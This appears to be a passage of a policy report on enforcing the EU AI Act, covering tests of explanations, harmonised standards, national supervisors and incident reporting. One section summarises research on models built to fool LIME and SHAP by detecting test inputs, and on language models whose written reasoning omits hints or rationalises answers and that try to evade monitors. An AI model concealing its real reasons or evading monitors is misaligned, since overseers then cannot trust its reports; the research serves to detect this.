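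A system built on a language model can state its reasoning in words, either before it answers or when asked. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text. The explanation is deficient if it omits a factor that changes the answer. An inspector could test for this by submitting the same CV under two names. If the score changes but the stated reasons mention only work experience, the explanation is incomplete at best.

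### Testing an explanation

Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system does. For attributions, the usual check is a deletion test:

1. Record the system's score for a real case, say 0.82.
2. Take the three features that the explanation names as most important, replace them with neutral values such as those of an average patient, and record the new score, say 0.79.
3. Restore the case, replace three features chosen at random, and record the score again, say 0.78.
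4. Compare the two drops.

The named features moved the score by 0.03 and the random ones by 0.04, so the explanation has not identified what drives the output. If it had, the score might have fallen to 0.40 in the second step. One random draw could be a fluke, so the tester should repeat the third step with many random sets of three features and run the whole test on several hundred cases.

An explanation can be correct and still fail a deletion test. If two blood tests measure nearly the same thing, the system can rely on one when the other is removed, and the score will barely change. The tester can check for this by removing related features together. Neutral values may also create a patient unlike any in the training data, and the score may then change because the input is unusual.

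The second test is for stability. The tester raises a patient's heart rate from 92 to 93, confirms that the score has hardly changed, and compares the explanations. If the main reason switches from temperature to age, a nurse cannot rely on either explanation. Running the same case twice first is worthwhile, because methods that use random sampling can give different explanations for the same input. A useless method could still pass the test by always giving "age" as the reason.

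In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues studied heat maps meant to mark which parts of a picture influenced an image classifier. When they replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, some kinds of map looked much the same as before. Those maps mostly showed the outlines in the picture, so they could not have revealed what the classifier had learned.

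A tester can also apply two attribution methods to the same case and count how many of the top three features they share. Low overlap is a reason to distrust both methods until a deletion test shows which one better identifies the features the system relies on. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that such disagreements are common and that practitioners have no established way to resolve them. A provider can therefore submit whichever result looks best. High overlap is limited evidence that the methods are right, because similar methods can make the same mistake.

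None of these tests shows whether an explanation helps anybody. To find that out, the tester has to randomly assign people to work with or without the explanation, and include cases in which the system is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 US hospital clinicians who judged written cases of acute breathing failure. Some saw predictions from a normal model, and some from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to overdiagnose pneumonia in patients over 80. The explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays.

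| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Normal model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations did not significantly reduce the damage from the biased model, even though some heat maps highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis. Explanations therefore can't be assumed to work as a safeguard. A hospital that relies on nurses to spot the triage system's mistakes should have to show that the nurses can spot them.

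### Explanations that hide the real reason

Someone can also design a system so that its attributions mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that decided purely on a sensitive feature. One used race to classify 6,172 criminal defendants from Florida. SHAP and LIME, a similar method, both feed a model artificial variations of a case, so the researchers added a component that detected artificial inputs and applied a harmless rule to them. The model still classified real defendants by race, but the explanations mostly pointed to an irrelevant feature. The technique worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

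A deletion test also uses artificial inputs, so a system built like this could pass one. An inspector who suspects deliberate concealment should compare the system's outputs for real people who differ in little except the sensitive feature, or examine the code.

Language models can give incomplete reasons for their answers without anybody intending it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that mentioned it.

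Failures also occur without planted hints, though much less often in better models. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and argued for each answer. This kind of rationalisation appeared in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Because the two experiments measure different things, a model can be almost perfectly consistent and still not mention what influenced its answer.

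All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but an authority can run the same tests on any new one. Stated reasoning is likely to be more informative when the model needs to write it out to reach its answer. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing in such cases. Scoring a CV probably doesn't require much written reasoning, so a recruitment system's stated reasons deserve more suspicion than the written steps of a long calculation.

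### Whether after-the-fact explanations should count as evidence

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that regulators should not accept explanations added to an unreadable model. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model itself, so a simpler one must be wrong for some people, and nobody knows in advance for whom. She adds that the unreadable model is often unnecessary. A few rules about age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system used in US courts.

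Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A developer looking for a bug wants an accurate explanation, but a lender explaining a rejection to a customer wants to avoid a lawsuit, and the lender chooses the explanation method and its settings. Several methods can give different but equally defensible results, so the customer can't show that the lender picked the wrong one.

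Financial supervisors have reasons to be less strict. In *Managing explanations*, a Financial Stability Institute paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) regard explainability as essential but accept that complex models are often difficult to explain. According to a summary by cdbf.ch, strictly applying existing rules on banks' models would effectively prohibit the most advanced ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that the explanation required should depend on how critical the use is, so an internal chatbot would need less explanation than a system that affects customers.

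Rudin's case is convincing for credit scoring and similar work with tables of data, where a provider should have to show that a readable model would perform clearly worse. It is much weaker for X-rays or free text, where a readable model of similar quality may not exist. For those systems, an authority can reasonably use an attribution as a lead. It should investigate, for example, if a heat map repeatedly highlights the corner of an X-ray where one hospital prints its name. To check a lender for sex discrimination, an authority should submit matched applications from men and women and compare which ones the system accepts, rather than clear the lender because a SHAP chart gives sex no weight.

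## Setting standards and keeping them in line with international ones

An inspector who sends a lender matched applications from men and women has to decide how many pairs to send and how large a difference in results counts as a failure. If every authority decided for itself, the same system could pass in Vienna and fail in Madrid. The EU therefore has standards bodies write one set of tests and gives a legal advantage to providers that follow them.

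### From a legal phrase to a test

EU product laws have relied on standards since 1985 to give phrases such as "appropriate level" a technical meaning. Two private organisations, CEN and its counterpart for electrical technology, CENELEC, write the standards for AI. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

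CEN-CENELEC's *From Policy to Practice* (2026), a set of training slides, and the Commission's own accounts describe the route from law to standard:

1. The Commission sends a request that lists the standards it wants and the deadlines. CEN and CENELEC may refuse, but they can't make acceptance conditional on, say, funding.
2. Experts from the national bodies draft the text. Commission officials attend as observers but do not write or vote.
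3. The national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on the draft.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text.
5. The Commission assesses whether the standard meets the request and the law.
6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and it becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect.

For the triage system, the experts might require the provider to alter each vital sign by the typical error of the instrument that measures it, and to show that sensitivity falls by no more than two percentage points. An inspector can repeat that test and get the same result as the provider, which isn't possible when the standard requires only "appropriate" performance without defining a test.

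In its checklist for the fifth step, the Commission asks for tests of this kind. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible. However, one of the main drafts leaves a large choice to providers. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* reports that the draft requires them to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk. An inspector would still have to argue about whether those criteria were strict enough.

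Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the law. The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements listed there. If the annex links the test with altered vital signs to the rule on faults in Article 15 but links nothing to the rule on feedback loops, a provider that passes the test would still have to show in some other way that its system does not learn from its own wrong outputs.

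Standards are voluntary, so a provider can use its own tests if it can show that they satisfy the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if the provider follows a harmonised standard instead, the burden of proof moves to the public authorities. An authority that suspects the triage system of missing older patients would then have to prove that the system breaks the law even though it passed the official test. It could use the hospital's records, but they would have to be much better than if the provider had not followed the standard.

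If the test in a standard is itself flawed, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to the standard, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw its citation. An authority that finds a standard test without any 85-year-olds should therefore ask its government to object, as well as correcting the provider it is dealing with, because every other provider that passed the test has the same presumption of conformity.

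### The first standard and the missing ones

The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In June 2025 the Commission extended the deadline to August, but they missed that too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

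The August deadline was hardly realistic. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. Even this short extension required a formal decision, because the Commission can amend a request only by issuing a new one.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure for finishing standards. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group would complete the drafts, and the organisations would skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well. In that case, JTC 21 would address comments from the enquiry in the next version. The two organisations call the change exceptional and temporary. It saves months, but if a hospital pointed out during the enquiry that a robustness test ignored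 older patients, the standard could still be published without correcting the test.

The first standard for the Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission's citation of the standard took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), about three years and five months after the original request. The presumption of conformity has little practical use yet, because the Act's quality management duty does not apply until December 2027.

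EN 18286 sets out how providers in every sector should organise their work. The Commission had asked for a quality management standard that included post-market monitoring, so the standard should help an authority spot a provider that has no proper procedure for collecting complaints. An authority cannot use it to judge whether a triage system is accurate enough, because a provider could have all the right procedures and still sell a system that performs poorly for older patients.

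The standards on performance are much further behind:

| Subject | Number | Latest recorded position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft released for comment, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Under development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 in the July 2026 list | Under development |
| Accuracy and robustness | Formerly prEN 18229-2 | Split into two projects, both begun in August 2026 |

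The number prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard) has referred to two different documents. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue uses it for "Accuracy and robustness" and records a comment period that closed on 6 January 2026. In July, Portail Qualité used it for "Transparency" and listed no draft on accuracy and robustness among the major projects. This fits the decision to split the old draft into two projects, which DIN dates to August. A report that "prEN 18229-2 is progressing" could therefore refer to either subject.

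If the accuracy and robustness standards took as long as EN 18286, the Commission would cite them in early 2030, after both sets of high-risk rules have started to apply. They should take less time, because the experts can reuse the old draft. But to be ready when the rules for stand-alone systems start to apply, they have to get through drafting, enquiry, any vote and assessment in sixteen months. The Commission has said it could issue guidance to fill such gaps. Guidance would help providers and inspectors agree on a method, but would not create a presumption of conformity.

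### Taking over international standards

Much of the technical material already exists in international standards. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more. A provider that sells triage systems in Europe, Korea and Canada would prefer to test them once rather than separately for each market.

Two agreements let European standards bodies adopt international texts. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 covers CEN and ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 covers their electrotechnical counterparts, CENELEC and IEC. Under both, the European and international bodies can develop one text and vote on it in parallel. If the text is meant to support EU law, an assessor checks an early committee draft, and the European committee adds an annex linking clauses to the law. The committee can also add European modifications where the international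 text falls short. The European bodies can instead write their own standard and refer to an international one for a particular test.

Trade law favours international standards too. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a similar rule in the agreement's code of practice for standards bodies is more relevant here. Neither rule applies where an international standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. Using a standard "as a basis" also allows additions, so Europeans could adopt a robustness test and make its threshold stricter.

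The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, was unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management rules. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said the standard has a different concept of risk and a different overall objective from the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in a management system usually means uncertainty about whether the organisation will reach its goals, whereas in the Act risk means the probability and severity of harm to people.

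Suppose the triage provider learns that its system sends about 20 patients with sepsis to the back of the queue each year. A manager focused on the company's goals could weigh the likely compensation against the cost of a redesign and accept the risk. Under the Act, the provider has to start from the danger to patients, whatever it costs the company. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their AI affects people, so a certified company is probably better prepared than one with no management system. But the certificate gives no presumption of conformity, and an inspector should not treat it as evidence that the triage system complies.

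In 2024, JTC 21 also declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Working separately gives Europeans control over the content, and was probably necessary for quality management, but it means they have to write texts from scratch when they are already late. The case for separate work is weakest for test methods, because how to calculate sensitivity or rotate a photograph by 5 degrees does not depend on anyone's concept of risk. A sensible division would be to take the methods from ISO and IEC and set the thresholds and patient groups in Europe.

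### What happens when a test method changes

International test methods change, so a European standard that relies on one may no longer match the current version. ISO and IEC, for example, are replacing their 2022 specification on measuring classification performance with a broader standard that also covers regression, clustering and recommendation. A dated reference in a European standard covers only the edition it names, such as the 2022 one, while an undated reference gives only the document's number and means the latest edition.

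Suppose the EU cites a robustness standard in March 2028, and the standard's key test comes from an international method that alters one vital sign at a time. On 1 March 2029, ISO and IEC publish a new edition of the method, which also requires testers to change the mix of ages. The triage system passes the old test but fails the new one. From what date would the system have to pass the new test to keep its presumption of conformity?

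If the reference is undated, the new test applies from 1 March 2029, the day it is published. Patients get the better test at once, but the provider may lose its presumption of conformity that day, without any public authority having approved the change. ISO and IEC could also make the test easier in the same way. Such unapproved changes are hard to reconcile with *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case in which the EU's Court of Justice described harmonised standards as part of EU law and required the Commission to monitor their development in detail.

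A dated reference keeps the old test in place until JTC 21 revises the European standard. If JTC 21 starts immediately and needs two years, and the Commission takes two and a half months to cite the result, as it did with EN 18286, the new test takes legal effect in May 2031. With a transition period of eighteen months, the provider can rely on the old test until November 2032. Until then, the hospital would be using a system that has a known weakness but is officially presumed to comply.

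Periodic review is a safeguard in case nobody starts a revision. Standards bodies normally review their standards at least every five years, so JTC 21 would review this one by March 2033. With the same drafting and transition times, the old test would remain in use until November 2036. Five years is a reasonable interval for a standard on screw dimensions, but it is very long for AI because several generations of models may appear between two reviews.

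The Commission could also write the rules itself. Article 41 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets it issue common specifications. These give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission needed a year, the new test could apply from March 2030. However, Article 41 is meant for cases in which standardisation has failed. Among other conditions, it requires that no cited harmonised standard covers the requirement. One does in the example, so the Commission would first have to withdraw the citation. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

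The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of the medical device standards it recognises. Standards bodies write the standards, and the FDA decides which editions to recognise, in whole or in part. A manufacturer can then declare that its device conforms to a recognised edition instead of submitting all the underlying test data. When a new edition appears, the FDA can recognise it and announce a date until which it will still accept the old one. If a regulator took six months to recognise the revised robustness method and accepted the old one for two more years, the provider could use the new test from September 2029 and would have to use it from September 2031.

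| Mechanism | New test available | Old test no longer enough | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated reference | March 2029 | March 2029 | ISO and IEC |
| Recognition list | September 2029 | September 2031 | The regulator |
| Common specification | March 2030 | March 2030, unless the Commission allows a transition | The Commission |
| Dated reference, immediate revision | May 2031 | November 2032 | JTC 21, then the Commission |
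| Dated reference, revision after five-year review | May 2035 | November 2036 | JTC 21, then the Commission |

The dates depend on the assumed drafting and transition times, but the order would change only if those times were very different. For test methods, a recognition list looks like the best compromise. A public body approves every change, the provider gets time to adapt, and the regulator can accept a new test while rejecting a weaker threshold in the same document. The regulator needs staff who can judge each new edition. The Commission has some such staff, since it chose to assess the AI standards with its own officials instead of outside consultants.

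Until the EU has something similar, authorities still have some power to act. The Act requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and a new international edition is good evidence of what that is. An authority could run the revised test on the triage system in 2029 and use a bad result to challenge the presumption. It would have to show that the failure endangers real patients, because failing a test that the provider had no duty to use would not prove a breach.

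### Standards that serve two laws

If the triage system is a medical device, its provider must comply with both medical device law and the AI Act. If separate committees write the standards for each, the provider could easily end up with two risk files that use different definitions, or two robustness tests that require different data. The 2026 amendment, published on 24 July (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), therefore obliges the Commission to request standards that serve both the AI Act and sector law.

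A joint standard could also set the thresholds that JTC 21's accuracy standard probably cannot, because that one is written for all sectors. A joint standard for AI in medical devices could limit how many cases of sepsis a triage system may miss, or at least specify which groups of patients the provider has to test it on. But a joint standard needs experts from both fields and has to satisfy two laws, which adds coordination to a standard-setting process that is already late. A change in either law could also require revising the whole text. Stand-alone systems such as recruitment software will benefit less, because hiring has no comparable body of product standards.

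### Industry influence

Critics object that the companies the Act regulates are writing its standards. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google are deeply involved in setting standards, while independent experts are outnumbered and short of money. On the three national AI committees it examined, experts representing corporate interests made up 56% of the members in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands (Euronews, 2025).

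The Commission replies with a different figure from a March 2025 questionnaire, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. The two sets of figures concern different committees, so both may be right, but neither is conclusive. A questionnaire depends on who answers it, and a consultant who counts as independent may have technology companies as clients, which is why the complainants want consultants to disclose their clients. The Commission cannot check either figure, because the membership list it can see gives only the national body that appointed each expert.

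Head counts also don't show which organisations can keep taking part. In slides for a meeting of standards officials, the trade union confederation ETUC (2026) said that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. National bodies cast the votes, so an organisation would need an expert in each of 34 countries to influence them all, and ETUC does not have that. ETUC says its formal right to give an opinion has "limited teeth". The EU funds some participation, giving ETUC an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million, but these sums cover standards on all subjects.

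The Commission's best argument is that the work needs people who build AI systems. The complainants proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude every AI provider from JTC 21, and the committee would then probably write tests that don't work. Requiring members to disclose their interests instead would avoid that problem. Influence is also shared within the committee, since an organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness.

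Standards may prescribe paperwork instead of results, which is a danger for monitoring. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, said that the usual focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Companies have an interest in this focus, but it would occur to some extent without them, because no single accuracy threshold can fit all high-risk uses. An outsider could distinguish the two causes by checking the minutes to see whether anyone proposed a threshold and who argued against it.

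### Paywalls and secrecy

CEN and CENELEC do not let outsiders read the minutes of their standards committees. They share working documents only with the organisations that take part, and their code of conduct forbids members who use information from meetings to reveal who said what. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) gave data protection and copyright as the reasons for not publishing member lists and minutes, and noted that anyone interested can apply to join through a national body. Joining a standards committee is a lot to ask of a patient who wants to know why a test ignores people over 80.

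The finished standards are behind a paywall. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers EN 18286 only as a paid download. But in March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose any standard it has cited. On that reading, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since October 2026. The ruling does not cover the drafts of the accuracy and robustness standards, although the public enquiry will open them to comment.

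Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, arguing that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents. The Commission answered that drafts have no legal effect before they are cited, so the 2024 ruling does not cover them, and that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said that the department responsible for AI did not hold the minutes or the affiliations. Yet five officials in its AI unit have access to JTC 21's folders on the platform where the committee stores its minutes. The Commission may be right in law that reading a document on someone else's platform does not count as holding it, but it can find out more than the public can.

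In a statement attached to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC pointed to their public rules of procedure and the public enquiry. They said they had gone further for AI than for other subjects, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. People can learn from these what the committee is working on, but not who argued for which test.

The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, raised the question, left open by the Court, of whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The inquiry ended on 25 November. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps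 to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, a suggestion that is not binding. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made that request public two days later.

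The finding is fair about the Commission's own conduct, but the review she relied on has so far led to the citation of only one standard, which contains no performance test. The case for openness will be stronger once the accuracy standard is available. If that standard lets providers choose the threshold, an authority challenging a provider's choice would benefit from knowing which thresholds the experts considered and why they rejected them.

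A presentation from the Council of the EU recommends that authorities join the national committees that follow JTC 21's work. Authorities that join do not have to wait for the minutes to become public. An official who has seen a triage system fail in a hospital can propose a test for that failure before the standard is final, while the text is still fairly easy to change.

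## Who monitors, and what information reaches them

An official can propose a test for a failure only after hearing about it. If a patient with sepsis dies at the back of the triage queue, the ward staff are the first to know. The authority that could act may be in another city or in Brussels, and it will find out only if somebody has a duty or a reason to tell it.

### One AI authority, several regulators, or a mixture

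A country can put a single authority in charge of all high-risk AI. This makes sense while experts are scarce, because one team of machine-learning specialists can serve every sector. The team might also notice that a recruitment system and a credit-scoring system have the same fault because both use the same language model. People can send all their complaints to one place. But the specialists may not know how many cases of sepsis a good nurse would miss, which they would need to know to judge a system that detects it. The maker of an AI medical device would also have to answer to two regulators for the same product.

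The alternative is to leave AI to the regulators that already supervise hospitals, banks and toy makers. They know their fields and have inspectors and reporting systems. However, a medical device authority in a small country might see only three AI cases a year, too few to keep a specialist busy. It may also interpret an "appropriate level" of accuracy differently from the bank supervisor.

The AI Act combines the two approaches. Future of Life Institute's *Article 74* sets out how monitoring is divided among national authorities by default, and the 2026 amendment defines the AI Office's share.

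| Where the AI system is used | Supervisor under the Act | Supervisor in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | The existing authority for that product | Existing federal and state authorities |
| Financial services of regulated banks and insurers | The financial supervisor | Mostly BaFin, the federal financial supervisor |
| Policing, migration, justice and democratic processes | A data protection authority or an equally independent body | An independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency |
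| EU institutions | The European Data Protection Supervisor | Not applicable |
| Systems built by the general-purpose model's own provider, or integrated into very large platforms and search engines | The AI Office, with exceptions | The AI Office, with exceptions |
| Most other uses, such as recruitment and education | Whichever authority the country designates | The Federal Network Agency |

Member states can move product and financial supervision to another authority if they ensure coordination, so a largely central model is also legal.

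A mixed system causes the most trouble where two supervisors' responsibilities meet. Suppose a German credit agency sells the same score to a bank and a mobile phone company. BaFin is responsible when the bank uses it to refuse a loan, and the Federal Network Agency is responsible when the phone company uses it to refuse a contract. Each authority may see only part of the evidence about the same model, so a mixed system works only if they share the information they receive. It still seems the best choice for most countries, because medical and financial expertise takes longer to build than a team of AI testers.

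The amendment's text from the Future of Life Institute leaves national authorities in charge of regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide, even when the provider also built the underlying model. The AI Office supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's corporate group. If an unrelated employer misuses a model developer's recruitment system, the national authority deals with the employer and the AI Office with the developer. A national authority that suspects the developer can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

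Providers supervised by the AI Office report serious incidents to it, and the AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the representative is based in Ireland and someone is harmed in Austria, the amendment requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but does not require it to inform the Austrian one.

### National authorities in late 2026

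Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors notified bodies. By 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 had designated both, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute. Twelve had drafted laws, made announcements or appointed one of the two, and six had appointed neither. Germany has since completed its law, which brings the number with both authorities to at least ten. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that member states were still discussing the appointment of market surveillance authorities when they met on 18 November.

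Countries have chosen different structures. Cyprus gave the whole role to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland designated 15 existing bodies. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, and Poland's bill would create a new commission. A provider that sells its triage system in all these countries would report similar incidents to a telecommunications regulator in one and a health regulator in another. In a country with no authority, it would have nobody to report to. This does little harm yet, because the reporting duty has almost no effect before December 2027, but countries without an authority have only a year left to designate one.

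### Germany's division of work

Germany's law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), which also regulates telecommunications and energy, became the main market surveillance authority, the contact point for other countries and the central office for complaints.

The government explained its choice in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the bill it submitted in March. It rejected a single authority for all AI mainly because setting one up would have taken too long. It also decided against having the data protection authorities supervise policing and migration systems. It argued that these authorities had no experience of product regulation and would have competed with the Federal Network Agency for scarce AI specialists.

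The Act requires fully independent supervision of AI in policing, migration and justice, so the bill created a chamber that takes no instructions. Its members are the agency's president and vice-presidents, who also run the rest of the agency. This saves staff, but the same people must be fully independent in one role and not in the other. Under the bill, the agency also needs the finance ministry's agreement to enforce the law against a federal tax authority it suspects of breaking the Act. If the two cannot agree by a deadline, the case passes to the ministry, which would then be investigating its own administration.

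In Germany, any of three authorities could be responsible for the triage system. If it is a medical device, the existing device authority is responsible. If it is a stand-alone system, the Federal Network Agency is responsible, unless the hospital counts as a public body of one of the 16 states, in which case that state's law determines which authority is responsible. The industry association Bitkom warns in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* of a patchwork for systems in state bodies. States may hand oversight of these systems to the Federal Network Agency.

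The bill estimates that the agency needs 43 posts and about €13.5 million a year until 2028. Its figures for working time, at 1,600 hours a post, imply the following division:

| Task at the Federal Network Agency | Approximate posts |
|---|---|
| Market surveillance | 18 |
| Complaints | 6 |
| Overseeing tests of high-risk systems | 6 |
| Advising and coordinating other authorities | 4 |
| Remaining tasks, including support for innovation | 9 |

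BaFin would need about 20 posts for its own market surveillance, and the states would need about 170, spread over many kinds of product. The government extrapolated the states' figure from a survey, and all these figures are estimates of need, not approved budgets. The four coordination posts look too few, because Germany's case for a mixed system depends on a central team that provides AI expertise to the other authorities. According to the bill, this team will have to hire outside experts.

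A parliamentary committee added two reviews of the structure, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The first is due within 18 months, by late January 2028. The rules for stand-alone systems will have applied for eight weeks by then, so reviewers can judge whether the authorities cooperate, but hardly whether they find deficient systems. The second review, due within three years, will be more informative.

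### What providers collect

Article 72, as reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's guide *Art. 72 AI Act*, requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The triage provider might compare its scores with the final diagnoses of 500 patients from each of ten hospitals every three months, broken down by age. It would then probably see within a few months that the system was missing older patients. This monitoring is better suited to finding a gradual decline than the other channels, which mostly depend on somebody noticing a particular case.

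But the provider decides what to measure, within the limits of the law, and it depends on hospitals to send the diagnoses. For policing systems the data may be missing altogether, because the monitoring duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities. The results also stay with the provider unless they reveal a risk or an incident it must report, or the authority asks for them. An authority should therefore request the monitoring results of a few providers every year, including some that nobody has complained about.

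The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The amendment replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for stand-alone systems begin. Providers will have little time to adapt, and they may use another format. The template could still be very useful if it included sensitivity by age group and a level at which the provider must investigate, because officials could then compare competing systems directly.

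### Serious incidents and their deadlines

A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that leads to one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires the provider to report it to the authority in the country where it happened. The provider must do so as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and within these limits:

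| Incident | Latest report after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement harming people in several countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The deployer usually learns of an incident first. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and to report any serious incident immediately to the provider, then to the authority. If a deployer such as a hospital cannot reach the provider, it must make the full report itself. Even if nobody has been hurt, deployers who think a system poses a risk must stop using it and tell the provider and the authority. Authorities could learn of problems much earlier this way than through incident reports, but the duty has no deadline in days, and a hospital that relies on the software has a reason to keep using it.

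Suppose that in 2028 a hospital uses a triage system that is not a medical device and that went on sale after the high-risk rules began.

| Date | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A patient with sepsis dies after waiting four hours | None set for noticing the software's role |
| 6 March | A doctor reviewing the death sees that the system gave a low priority, and the hospital tells the provider and the authority | Immediately |
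| 16 March | The provider sends its report, which may be incomplete at first | 10 days from becoming aware |
| 23 March | The authority takes appropriate measures | 7 days from receiving the report |

The authority must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it acts. Each country receives only its own reports, so if one patient dies in each of five countries, the Commission may be the first to learn of all five deaths.

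After an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. Updating a medical system might help later patients but destroy the evidence, so the provider should save a copy of the old version first.

Article 73 is unclear about whose knowledge starts the reporting period, because it refers to the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer". The more likely reading is that the deployer's knowledge counts only when the deployer has to report. Under that reading, if the hospital in the example had waited until 20 March to tell the provider, the report would not have been due until 30 March. The longest delay may come before the hospital suspects a problem, because very old patients with sepsis often die even with good care. The doctor might therefore never have checked the priority score, and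 the reporting period would not have started.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

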